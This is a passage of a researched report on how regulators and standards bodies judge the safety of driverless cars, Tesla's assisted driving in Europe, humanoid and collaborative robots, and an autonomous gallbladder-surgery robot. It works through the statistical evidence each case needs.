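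Until April 2026, a company could advance to the next permit without driving a minimum distance. Companies must now first complete 50,000 test miles with a driver for ordinary cars, or 10,000 for vehicles that stay below 25 mph. For heavy lorries, they must complete 500,000 miles with a driver, then another 500,000 without one before deployment.

These distances demonstrate some experience but are too short to show that a company's cars are safe. By the 3/*t* rule, 50,000 miles without an injury crash supports only the claim that the injury-crash rate is below 60 per million miles, about 16 times the human rate in Waymo's comparison. The DMV therefore relies heavily on what the company submits. Manufacturers must state the operational design domain, explain how the car reaches a safe stop after a failure, and give police and firefighters a plan for dealing with the car. For deployment, they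 must also certify that the car can obey the rules of the road.

The new rules also changed what companies report. Companies used to report "disengagements", times when the automation switched off or the test driver took over. The number of disengagements is a poor measure of safety, partly because a company can lower it by telling its drivers to intervene less. Companies now report system failures and every time a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane. During testing, they must also report hard braking on faster roads, which can cause rear-end collisions.

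When a power cut darkened San Francisco's traffic lights on 20 December 2025, Waymo's driverless cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, a common-cause failure across a whole fleet. Dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and one waited on hold for 53 minutes. Since July 2026, companies have had to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds.

The DMV's only formal penalties used to be suspending or revoking a permit. In August 2023, after Cruise cars had blocked emergency crews and one had collided with a fire engine, it instead persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily. The DMV can now order such a cut, restrict the roads, weather or hours in which cars operate, or require a person on board. To have a restriction lifted, the company must submit data showing how it has dealt with the problem. The freeway bar on Waymo was one such restriction.

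Police can now send a driverless car's manufacturer a notice of a traffic violation. The manufacturer has 72 hours to pass the notice to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer saw a clear danger. The notice carries no set penalty, whereas a human driver would usually pay a fine for the same violation and could eventually lose their licence.

### Where the burden of proof lies

California decides who may operate driverless cars on its roads. Federal law governs whether a manufacturer may sell the vehicle in the United States, and other countries divide the decision differently.

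| | US federal law | UN and EU type approval | Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must prove what | The manufacturer certifies its own car; to force a recall, the regulator must show a safety defect | The manufacturer must satisfy an authority before sale | The company must satisfy the government before the car may drive itself |
| Evidence | Compliance with equipment and crash standards; crash reports afterwards | Tests, audits and, for driverless cars, a safety case | Evidence that the car drives safely and legally by itself |
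| Software updates | No prior approval | The authority checks whether the approval still applies | The company must keep meeting the conditions of its authorisation |
| Position in late 2026 | In force | EU rules in force; UN regulation awaiting the end of an objection period | Passed in 2024; full scheme planned for late 2027 |

### Self-certification and recall

US federal safety standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, but none tests whether software can drive a car without a human. A manufacturer certifies that its car meets the standards and can then sell it. If the manufacturer later learns of a safety defect, it must tell NHTSA and offer a remedy. NHTSA can also open an investigation and order a recall, but it must then show that the car has a safety defect.

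When a company can install new software without an official's approval, it can correct faults quickly. Cruise did this in November 2023, when it recalled 950 cars to change how they responded after a collision. But Waymo also needed no approval to install the 2025 release that made its cars pass stopped school buses.

Recalls also depend on companies reporting honestly. In November 2024 Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false report about the San Francisco crash and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

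State and federal regulators can respond very differently to the same fault. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a sign in California. A tiny rounding error had caused the software to register that it had lost the car's position, so the automation shut down, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. The DMV withdrew the company's driverless permit, but NHTSA accepted a software correction to the three affected cars as sufficient. NHTSA was judging a specific defect, whereas the DMV had to decide whether it still trusted the company to test without a driver.

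Congress has considered requiring more evidence. In 2017 the House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have made companies submit safety assessments, but the Senate never voted on it. In early 2026 House members took up a new bill of the same name, which would require manufacturers to prepare a safety case. In its *Notice and Request for Comment*, NHTSA asked the public about the new UN rules for automated driving and how the US position on them might relate to future domestic action.

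### Approval before sale

Under type approval, a manufacturer submits a design to a national authority, which tests it and checks the documents before anyone can buy the car. A simple part, such as a headlamp, has to pass fixed tests, such as one for brightness. A driverless car faces too many situations for a fixed list of tests to cover, so the European Union also requires the manufacturer to document that its automated driving system poses no unreasonable risk to passengers or other road users.

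In June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle rules adopted a similar approach for a much larger group of countries. Its regulation on automated driving systems relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring after release than on pass/fail tests, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). Connected Automated Driving notes that the manufacturer must also report critical events once the cars are in use.

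The forum's experts debated who counts as a road user. The organisation Sentient Futures proposed including animals, and some experts asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects. The experts postponed the question. The draft already lists animal behaviours among the situations a car may meet.

The regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July, and it will take effect unless more than a fifth of the countries in the 1958 agreement on vehicle rules object within six months. That many probably won't object, since CTV News reports that the countries that took part in the June vote backed it unanimously. A country applying the regulation will then generally have to accept approvals granted by the others, so a weak assessment in one country could let unsafe cars onto the roads in many countries.

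The United States, Canada and China voted for identical rules under a separate 1998 agreement, which doesn't require them to accept each other's approvals. Their votes oblige them to consider the rules at home, but not to adopt them. A robotaxi approved in Germany would therefore still need to meet American requirements before it could carry passengers in Phoenix.

### The careful and competent driver

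Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles that aim for self-driving cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for safer roads overall. A company must then show that its car can drive itself safely and legally. Once the government authorises the car, the company is responsible for how it drives, and a person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for most driving offences while the car is driving itself.

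This standard is stricter than a comparison with all human drivers, such as Waymo's, which includes drunk and distracted ones. It is also harder to measure, because nobody keeps separate crash statistics for careful and competent drivers. One solution is to model such a driver. Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of a car travelling at 30 mph, and the model driver takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. The model driver needs about 26 metres to stop, so if the pedestrian is 30 metres away, a self-driving car that hits them fails the comparison. At 20 metres, the model driver would also hit the pedestrian, at about 21 mph, so the self-driving car would fail only if it did worse. But a careful driver might have slowed down beforehand because children were playing nearby, which a model of reaction times leaves out.

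The UN regulation uses almost the same phrase, "competent and careful". In a proposal recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), Britain suggested that manufacturers explain how they apply this standard. Manufacturers could use a reference driver, as in this example, or judge the car's behaviour directly, and they would have to allow for national differences. Two manufacturers could therefore use different tests for the same legal standard.

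The British Act also deals with problems like those at Cruise. A company that withholds relevant safety information or gives false information commits a crime, and the manager responsible can also be guilty. Independent inspectors will investigate incidents to find their causes without assigning blame. The government can suspend or withdraw an authorisation, or fine the company. As of June 2025, it planned to allow pilot passenger services from spring 2026 and to bring the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

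### Tesla's assisted driving in Europe and America

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers, brakes and changes lanes, but a human driver must watch the road and remains legally responsible, so it is a driver assistance system and the rules for driverless cars do not apply. In the United States, Tesla has sold it under self-certification and updated it without prior approval. In Europe, Tesla needed approval first, and obtained it in the Netherlands in April 2026 after the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, examined the system for more than 18 months.

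The system did not fit the UN rules for driver assistance. It uses one large network that turns sensor data directly into driving commands. In slides titled *ADAS L2 developments*, Gouweleeuw and Mostert (2026) of RDW explain that such a network sometimes cannot be held to specific limits and is difficult to test repeatably. For example, a rule may require a car to abort a lane change under exact conditions, but engineers cannot simply write that rule into a network that learned to drive from examples.

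RDW therefore used Article 39 of the EU's type approval law, which allows exemptions for new technology. The manufacturer must explain why its system conflicts with the existing rules and present test results showing at least equivalent safety. According to Electrek (2026), Tesla's programme included more than 4,500 track scenarios and 13,000 rides with customers. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* reports that RDW also made more than 1,000 test runs itself and used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe.

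That distance is about 1.1 million miles. RAND calculated that showing an injury rate no higher than that of American drivers would take 3.9 million miles without a reported injury. RDW compared the test cars with recent Teslas without the system, which is a more suitable comparison, but a small difference in injuries would still be very hard to detect. The approval must therefore rest largely on the tests, the audit of Tesla's processes and the driver monitoring.

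Outsiders cannot fully check this evidence because RDW keeps commercially sensitive parts confidential. Independent researchers said that safety statistics Tesla gave RDW were misleading marketing, according to NL Times' *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process* (2026). RDW denied that Tesla had misled it and said it had verified the data and done its own tests. In its first explanation, RDW called the system safer than other driver assistance systems, but in the June explanation it called the system "at least as safe".

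By June, nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands with no "relevant incidents", a term RDW does not define. At the American rate, human drivers would have had about 11 reported injuries and 0.2 deaths over that distance, so a record free of injuries would be encouraging, but the absence of deaths alone would mean little. The record also measures the system together with its human supervisors, not the system alone.

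The European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, doubts that those supervisors will stay attentive. In *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge*, it argues that people supervise a system less well as it becomes more capable. Tesla's cameras can check that drivers' eyes are on the road, but drivers may still be thinking about something else. The Council also objects that the EU committee deciding on wider approval meets in private.

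Governments obtained changes before that decision. Tesla reduced how far drivers could set the system to exceed the speed limit, from 50 percent to 10 percent. On a road with a limit of 50 km/h, the old setting allowed 75 km/h, which more than doubles the braking distance. Tesla also tightened driver monitoring and renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving. *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that RDW assessed the speed and name changes and decided that the original approval still covered the system.

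A lower speed setting is much easier to assess than a retrained network. RDW cannot spend 18 months assessing every release, so it has to judge which updates could affect the exemptions. It also now requires Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly.

EU countries are due to vote on 15 December 2026 on whether to authorise Tesla's assisted driving technology at EU level. Approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 members, representing 65 percent of the population. France has said it will vote in favour. A rejection would invalidate the approvals already granted by the Netherlands and nearly a dozen other countries, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026).

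In the United States, NHTSA had two open investigations into the system in April 2026. One concerned its failure to detect poor camera visibility or warn drivers about it, and the other traffic violations such as running red lights. RDW points out that the American and European software versions differ, so neither investigation shows that cars in Europe have the same faults. For the same reason, Tesla cannot simply count its much larger American mileage as evidence for the European version.

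Europe checks more before sale, but the United States has stronger institutions for learning from crashes. Manufacturers there must report crashes involving assisted driving to NHTSA, which can investigate and order recalls. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* notes that the EU has no central agency for monitoring such crashes. If a rare fault caused one crash in each of several European countries, each national authority might see only an isolated accident.

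## Robots that work beside people

Before a driverless car can carry passengers, someone has to judge how well its software recognises people. Makers of factory robots have mostly avoided that question by keeping people out of the robot's reach, or by stopping the robot when someone comes near, whatever program it is running. About five million robots now work in factories, according to Euronews' *Cinq millions de robots travaillent désormais en usine* (2026), and a typical one is an arm bolted to the floor. These methods suit humanoids badly, because a humanoid walks among people on two legs and falls over when someone cuts its power.

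### Safety that ignores the task program

ISO 10218, revised in 2025, is the main standard for industrial robots. Its first part treats a robot as an incomplete machine (ISO, 2025) because the danger also depends on the tool, the load and the workplace. A soft gripper and a knife on the same arm need different protection. The second part covers the finished installation. The standard does not cover medical robots, household robots or service robots in places open to the public.

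The oldest protection is a fence with a switch on the gate. When the gate opens, a safety circuit separate from the task program cuts the motors' power, and brakes hold the arm in place. The switch, circuit and brakes together form the safety function. Engineers commonly design it to performance level d of the machinery standard ISO 13849, which requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. The task program has no such target, so a factory can replace it with a neural network without weakening this protection.

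Some jobs need people and robots in the same space. A 2016 technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, set out how to do this, and ISO has since moved most of it into ISO 10218. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* lists four methods. In a safety-rated monitored stop, the robot stands still while a person is in its area, and the safety circuit cuts the power if the robot moves. In hand guiding, the person leads the arm directly. Speed and separation monitoring lets the robot keep working as long as it can stop before anyone reaches it. Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps the force too low to injure.

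### How far away is far enough

For speed and separation monitoring, engineers calculate a minimum distance between person and robot. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, from a maker of safety equipment, gives the 2024 formula for a hazard that moves:

*S* = *KT* + *D* + *M* + *Z*.

Here *K* is the person's walking speed, which the standard sets at 1.6 metres per second, and *T* is the time from detection until the robot stops. *D* allows for an arm stretched out ahead of the body, *M* is how far the robot travels before it stops, and *Z* covers measurement errors and worn brakes.

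Suppose a mobile robot drives at 1 metre per second. Its safety circuit reacts in 0.1 seconds, and it then brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared, which takes another 0.4 seconds. In that half second the person walks 0.8 metres. The robot travels 0.1 metres while reacting and 0.2 metres while braking. With 0.85 metres for the outstretched arm and 0.1 metres for errors, the distance is

0.8 + 0.85 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 2.05 metres.

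*Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring* shows that the sum in ISO/TS 15066 is much the same, but with six terms instead of four. Both versions guarantee performance in the strict sense, but only if their assumptions hold. For example, someone running at 3.2 metres per second would cover 0.8 metres more than the formula allows.

A laser scanner that enforces this distance stops the robot even for a passing cart, so researchers have tried to make the monitoring more selective. Factories usually run the robot at one constant speed, low enough to be safe in the worst collision possible at that workplace, which slows the work. The deep-learning framework mentioned above locates the people in the workspace and lets the robot speed up when every part of their bodies is far enough away. This saves time, but it makes a learned component part of the safety function, so the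 robot could accelerate towards an arm that the network overlooks.

Power and force limiting needs different arithmetic. ISO/TS 15066 gives a limit for each part of the body. For the chest it is 140 newtons if the robot presses someone against a wall, and twice that for a brief impact. The specification treats the collision as a mass hitting a spring, so that the peak force is

*F* = *v*√(*μk*), with *μ* = *m*₁*m*₂/(*m*₁ + *m*₂),

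where *v* is the speed of impact, *k* the stiffness of the body part, and *m*₁ and *m*₂ the moving masses of person and robot. The specification's values for the chest are 40 kilograms and 25,000 newtons per metre. If the arm and its load act like a mass of 15 kilograms, *μ* is about 10.9 kilograms, and the arm may move at no more than 0.54 metres per second. This is why collaborative robots are light, padded and slow. They also carry less than ordinary industrial robots.

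### When cutting the power makes things worse

Each of these methods relies on the robot being harmless when it is stationary and unpowered, but a two-legged robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance. An earlier model of Digit, Agility Robotics' humanoid, weighs about 65 kilograms and stands 1.75 metres tall. If it toppled like a rigid pole, its head would hit the floor at about 7 metres per second. The fall would release about 560 joules, some 350 times the 1.6 joules that roughly corresponds to the specification's limit for a brief impact on the chest. A real robot's knees would buckle, and a person underneath would absorb only part of the energy.

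Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* recounts that the third generation of Digit, the company's robot, had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit fell if the controller lost contact with it, which was an unforeseen hazard. Later versions carry an onboard safety computer that can intervene when the main software makes a bad decision. According to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*, this computer meets performance level d. Digit also gained a category 1 stop, which keeps the motors powered until the robot has come to rest, then cuts the power.

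A controlled stop takes time, which increases the distance a robot must keep from people. Suppose a humanoid walks at only 0.5 metres per second but needs a full second to step to a halt after a reaction time of 0.1 seconds. In those 1.1 seconds, the person walks 1.76 metres and the robot 0.3. With the same allowances as before, the separation formula gives a distance of about 3 metres, almost a metre more than the wheeled robot needs at twice the speed.

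The formula also assumes that the danger is over once the machine has stopped, when the person may be standing right next to it. A robot arm with its brakes on is safe to stand beside, but a humanoid that has stopped walking still has to balance. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that Agility's Digit 5, unveiled in September 2026, uses new sensors and AI algorithms to detect people nearby and then stops or sits down if necessary. Sitting gives the robot something close to the safe stopped state it lacked, but sitting down requires working motors and balance control. In run-time assurance terms, sitting is the backup manoeuvre, and a broken knee joint could disable it when the robot needs it.

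Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, written by a member of the American expert group that advises ISO, argues that today's safety systems are too crude for such machines. It proposes a middle layer that interprets the robot's surroundings and chooses among several responses, so that the robot rarely has to stop abruptly. The criticism seems right for balancing robots, but the proposed layer would be harder to verify than a fence switch. Engineers can verify the switch because it does one thing and doesn't have to interpret a scene, which the layer could get wrong.

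### Standards still in draft

ISO is writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". ISO lists it as a committee draft, a stage at which national experts comment before the wider vote. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) gives a start date of July 2025 and a three-year timeline, which would put publication in mid-2028. A second part, on installing the robots in a workplace, will follow.

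The draft applies only where the public is excluded or restricted. Homes and shops come under the standard for service robots, ISO 13482, which is also being replaced. ISO (2024) circulated the new edition as a draft, and it had reached the final approval stage by September 2026, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026). The French site also summarises a buyers' guide that covers five ISO texts relevant to humanoids and legged robots, none of them published according to the guide.

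Other standards documents are at earlier stages or address other matters. ISO has a working draft for industrial mobile robots that excludes balancing robots, another that collects requirements common to industrial and service robots, and a committee draft on the datasets used to train and test humanoids. In the United States, a standards group is preparing a technical report on balancing robots. *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* (Jin, 2026) describes a new international standard for testing how well walking robots cope with stairs, slopes and obstacles, but doing well on these tests does not show that a robot is safe to stand next to.

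*Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (Robotics & Automation News, 2026) cites a projection that manufacturers will ship more than 50,000 humanoid robots in 2026. But research on standards for these robots is limited. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with standards.

China is moving faster. Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that China's market regulator approved the country's first six national standards for humanoids in October 2026. They take effect on 1 April 2027. Most of the figures in *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), an interview with one of the drafters in 北京日报 (Beijing Daily), concern ability. The drafter says a robot should, at a minimum, grasp rigid objects successfully 90 percent of the time and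 fragile or flexible ones 85 percent of the time, and update its estimate of its own posture 200 times a second.

The advised maximum speed for a robot close to people is 0.5 metres per second. That is about half a strolling pace, but if a 65-kilogram humanoid walked stiffly into someone's chest at that speed, the ISO/TS 15066 model would give a force of about 390 newtons, well above the limit of 280. Padding would reduce the force. The six standards are also voluntary, according to RFID世界网's *首批六项人形机器人国标发布* (2026).

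In August China's industry ministry published a draft plan for at least 100 key humanoid standards by 2028, on subjects including test methods, safety governance and ethics, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). The government also wants the capacity to deploy humanoids by the ten thousand. Common definitions would let buyers compare machines that manufacturers now measure in different ways. The number of standards planned gives little indication of how strict any of them will be.

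### Learned policies and the safety function

The newest task programs are vision-language-action models. They take camera images and an instruction, such as "put the part in the bin", and output the next movements of the robot's arms and hands. A conventional controller then turns these movements into motor commands. Developers train the models largely on recordings of people steering robots through tasks. Because nobody writes rules for the task, the models can handle jobs that are hard to program, but they can also fail in unexpected ways.

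Kim, Finn and Liang (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested an improved training method on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot moves household objects. Across four sets of tasks with 500 trials each, the average success rate rose from 76.5 to 97.1 percent, which leaves about 58 failures in 2,000 trials. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) then changed the scenes modestly, for example by moving the camera or starting the robot's arm in a different position, and success fell from about 95 to below 30 percent. The models also tended to ignore the written instruction, which suggests they had partly memorised the scenes.

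Even the higher figure is far from the reliability required of a safety function. A robot that made one attempt a minute and failed 2.9 percent of the time would fail 1.7 times an hour. Nearly all of those failures would be harmless, such as a dropped part. But if one in 10,000 of them endangered somebody, the rate of dangerous failures would be 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, about 170 times the limit for performance level d.

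Engineers keep the model outside the safety function, so it selects the robot's actions while a separate system controls whether the robot may move. Machine Design calls separating safety from navigation common practice. When a robot works behind a barrier, a learned policy that swings its arm the wrong way only breaks a part.

Without a barrier, the system has to detect people. In Digit 5, a learned component does this as part of the safety function. NVIDIA, whose computers will run the human detection, says that it and Agility will check Digit's safety software and AI components against standards such as IEC 61508 before final third-party certification. Agility wants to measure how often the detector fails and under which conditions, and to monitor it after deployment. These plans are sensible, but they require much the same evidence that developers of pedestrian detectors for cars have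 struggled to supply. The task is easier in a factory than on a street, because the operator can control the lighting, train the staff and have everyone wear the same bright vest.

### Where humanoids work now

Agility's robots work at nine customer sites, including plants run by Toyota and the car parts maker Schaeffler. At one Schaeffler plant, Agility's Digit robot takes baskets weighing about 11 kilograms off a press and loads them onto a conveyor, about one a minute, for two four-hour shifts. This version of Digit works behind a plexiglass barrier because it cannot detect people. Before Digit 5, Agility's Melonee Wise told Tech Briefs there were "zero" humanoids able to share a space safely with people. The company's chief business officer says a warehouse cannot build walls around each of 150 robots, so relying on barriers for safety limits Agility's sales.

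Agility reports more than 65,000 hours of operation. Even if no safety function had failed dangerously in that time, the 3/*t* rule would show only that the rate of dangerous failures is below about 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is 46 times the limit for performance level d. Showing by experience that the rate is below the limit would take 3 million hours without a dangerous failure. The robots also worked behind barriers, so those hours provide almost no evidence about how a robot behaves when someone walks up to it. Confidence in Digit 5 has to come from analysis of its safety system and from tests with people or dummies.

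The Italian company Generative Bionics covers its robot with a skin that senses touch and nearby objects, which may detect what a camera misses. The company plans its first tests in a working shipyard in early 2027 and a commercial launch between 2028 and 2030.

Robots are harder to deploy safely in homes than in factories, but companies are already selling them for home use. The Norwegian-American company 1X opened pre-orders for its home robot NEO in October 2025. NEO weighs about 30 kilograms, less than half as much as Digit, so it would fall with less energy. For chores NEO could not yet do by itself, 1X planned to have an employee steer it remotely with the owner's permission. The employee would control the task but would see the room through the robot's cameras, and could miss a toddler behind it.

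Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expects humanoids to be working outside safety barriers within 18 months. Erikk Cass of iMerit, a company that supplies training data, tells Koetsier that homes combine children, pets, clutter and changing light, and that humanoid makers are about a decade behind driverless car companies in collecting and learning from failures. Cass has a commercial interest in that view, but the comparison is fair. Waymo can compare its crashes per million miles with those of human drivers, but nobody publishes a similar figure for humanoids, and there is no obvious human benchmark for how often a household robot knocks someone over.

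Two lawsuits point to possible hazards, though their claims are allegations, not findings. In November 2025 the former head of product safety at Figure, an American humanoid robot company, sued it for unfair dismissal. The suit alleges that Figure fired the employee for warning that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. It also alleges that a malfunctioning robot cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure said that it dismissed the employee for poor performance. In the other suit, also filed in 2025, a technician alleges that a conventional robot arm knocked the technician unconscious while the robot was being disassembled at a Tesla factory. The defendants are Tesla and the robot maker FANUC. This case illustrates a limit of safety fences, which do not protect workers who have to go inside them for repairs.

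### Europe's rules from January 2027

The European Union's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. For most machines, manufacturers may assess conformity themselves. But an independent body must assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, and machines with such systems built in. This requirement covers only systems that ensure a safety function, so it does not apply to a vision-language-action model that only sorts parts behind a fence or under a separate safety computer.

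A learned human detector like Digit 5's might count as "self-evolving", a term the regulation does not define. On a narrow reading, the term covers only components that keep learning in use, so a detector with fixed weights would not be covered. On a broad reading, it covers any detector whose behaviour emerged from training, even if it never changes afterwards. The broad reading fits the regulation's purpose better, because a network with fixed weights is just as hard to trace to its requirements as one that keeps changing. The narrow reading would also let manufacturers certify for themselves the component on which people's safety depends most. Agility plans to expand in Europe early in 2027, so the question may soon be settled in practice.

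The regulation also requires software-based safety systems to record data about their safety decisions and keep it for a year. These records could reveal, before anyone is hurt, that a detector repeatedly registers people late.

European manufacturers normally follow a harmonised standard, which creates a legal presumption that their machine complies. According to Le Fil Robotique, no harmonised standard yet fully describes the safety of a walking humanoid. Manufacturers can still sell one, but they must show that it meets the law's general requirements. The applicable standards also depend on use, so the same humanoid may need a different justification for a production line than for a hotel lobby.

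The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, will later add its own requirements. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists AI-based safety components of products among high-risk systems, with robot-assisted surgery as its example. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendment did not postpone the machinery deadline, so the Machinery Regulation will govern learned safety components in robots for more than 18 months before the AI Act's high-risk duties apply.

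## Surgical robots: from successful trials to clinical use

Engineers make factory robots safe by keeping them away from people or limiting the force of contact. Neither method suits a surgical robot, which has to cut into a person. Its main safeguard is the surgeon, who in most cases controls every movement from a console. In July 2025, a team from Johns Hopkins University, Stanford and the company Optosurgical published an experiment in which a machine-learning system carried out part of a gallbladder removal without a surgeon at the controls. It succeeded on all eight pig organs tested, which had been removed from the animals.

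### Clipping and cutting two tubes

To remove a gallbladder, a surgeon frees it from the surrounding tissue, closes and cuts the duct that carries bile and the artery that supplies blood, and takes the organ out. The experiment covered only the middle step, in which the robot places three clips on each tube and cuts between them. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides this step into 17 tasks: one for grasping the gallbladder and eight for each tube, made up of three clips, one cut, and a return to the starting position after each of these.

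The system, SRT-H (Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer), runs on a research version of the da Vinci, a surgical robot that hospitals already use widely. It consists of two neural networks. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, the first network plans the work. Every three seconds, it processes the five latest images from the camera inside the operating area and produces the next task in words, a possible correction, and a flag showing whether the correction is needed. The project page, *SRT-H* (2025), gives "move the right gripper away from me" as an example of a correction. The second network receives the correction if the flag is on and the task if it is off. It combines this instruction with the camera images to generate about two seconds of robot movement. Because the instructions are in ordinary language, a surgeon can also correct the robot by speaking to it.

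Both networks learned by imitation. Two research assistants trained by a surgical resident steered the robot through more than 18,000 demonstrations on 34 pig organs, about 20 hours in all. To get many demonstrations from each organ, they used clips that did not lock and usually stopped the scissors before the blades closed. They began some demonstrations with an instrument in the wrong place and then showed how to recover. A network trained only on good technique may fail to recover from a small slip.

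In the eight test operations, the system completed all 17 tasks without a surgeon stepping in, although people reloaded the clips and changed the tools. It also corrected itself, as when the clip applier was about to close on both tubes and the planner redirected it to one. In a small comparison with one surgeon, the robot moved more smoothly but took about 41 percent longer. Axel Krieger, one of its developers, says in Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) that the team ran it slowly so that they could intervene.

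The planner chose the right task 97 percent of the time, but it chose the right correction from 18 kinds only 70 percent of the time. A wrong correction often does little harm, because the planner can issue a new one three seconds later. This works only when the error is reversible, such as a missed grip. If the robot cuts the wrong tube, a surgeon has to repair the damage.

### What eight successes support

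If the system fails in a share *p* of operations, its chance of eight successes in a row is (1 − *p*)⁸. That chance drops to 5 percent when *p* is 1 − 0.05^(1/8), or about 0.31. With 95 percent confidence, the experiment therefore shows only that the failure rate is below about 31 percent. (The 3/*n* rule would give 37.5 percent, because it is accurate only for larger numbers of trials.)

Counting tasks instead of operations gives the same bound. The robot completed 8 × 17 = 136 tasks, which puts the failure rate per task below about 2.2 percent if the tasks are independent. But an operation needs 17 successes in a row, and 0.978¹⁷ is about 0.69, so the upper bound on the failure rate per operation is still about 31 percent. A robot that failed at 1 percent of tasks would fail in about 16 percent of operations but still have a one-in-four chance of completing eight operations without a failure.

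Surgeons in the United States remove more than 750,000 gallbladders a year, so a failure rate of 1 percent would mean more than 7,500 failures a year. To show that the rate is below 1 percent, the team would need 299 operations without a failure, or about 475 with one failure. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 would require about 3,000 operations without a failure.

A supervising surgeon could prevent many failures from harming the patient. If the surgeon misses a share *q* of them, the rate of harm is *p* × *q*. The experiment gives no estimate of *q*, because nobody had to intervene. Krieger hopes that such robots will help tired surgeons at the end of the day, but a tired surgeon is probably also a worse supervisor. The operator in Uber's test car also had to watch a machine that seldom needed help.

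### From a rack to a living body

The 31 percent bound applies only to operations like the eight in the experiment. Hansen and colleagues describe a setup for the training data in which people had already exposed both tubes. One robot arm held the organ almost upright, a rack supported it, the camera stayed still, and a clamp kept bile from leaking out. In a living patient, breathing moves the tissue, and blood can hide the tubes.

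The developers also tested the system with red dye in place of blood, which it had not seen in training, and report that it still performed well. This tested whether the networks could handle a change of colour. A bleeding artery is a harder problem because the blood keeps flowing until someone stops it. Pausing when uncertain, which the robot can do on a detached organ, is dangerous during heavy bleeding.

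Anatomy also varies, and Hansen and colleagues excluded about 10 percent of the organs from the training data because the artery crossed the duct or branched. If the developers screened the eight test organs in the same way, the results provide no evidence about such cases. Even without screening, there is a 43 percent chance (0.9⁸) that none of the eight organs would have this anatomy. Before anyone relied on the system in patients, it would have to handle unusual anatomy or recognise it and hand over to the surgeon. Tests would need to include enough of these organs to measure how often the system does one or the other.

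Krieger said in July 2025 that the next step was to operate on living pigs, followed by a first study in people. An older Johns Hopkins system, the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), had already operated on a living pig under human supervision, according to ASME's *Robot Performs Laparoscopic Surgery*. The team announced that result in January 2022. STAR could stitch intestine, but it followed a hand-written sequence of steps and relied on markers on the tissue. SRT-H needs no markers, and its developers can train it for other operations by collecting new demonstrations.

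Suturing is one of the next targets. *SutureBot* (2025) provides 1,890 demonstrations of picking up a needle, passing it through tissue and tying a knot. Giving the network the exact point where the needle should enter improved its accuracy by 59 to 74 percent over a version that received only the task. SutureBot is a benchmark for comparing learned policies and is still far from a clinical trial.

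In July, ABC News' *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time* (2026) reported operations on living animals. Surgeons controlled the robots remotely, as the title of UC San Diego's *Surgeons use teleoperated humanoid robots to perform live surgery* states, so the operations were not autonomous. In September, Nordqvist (2026) wrote in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* that surgeons still control operations in hospitals.

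### Levels of surgical autonomy

In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) found 49 surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by December 2023 and sorted them into five levels of autonomy. Later reviews still use their figures. The table takes its descriptions of the two highest levels from *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*.

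| Level | What the robot does | What the surgeon does | Cleared robots | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, robot assistance | Follows the surgeon's movements | Controls it continuously | 42 | Da Vinci |
| 2, task autonomy | Carries out a programmed action | Chooses the action and supervises | 4 | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a waterjet |
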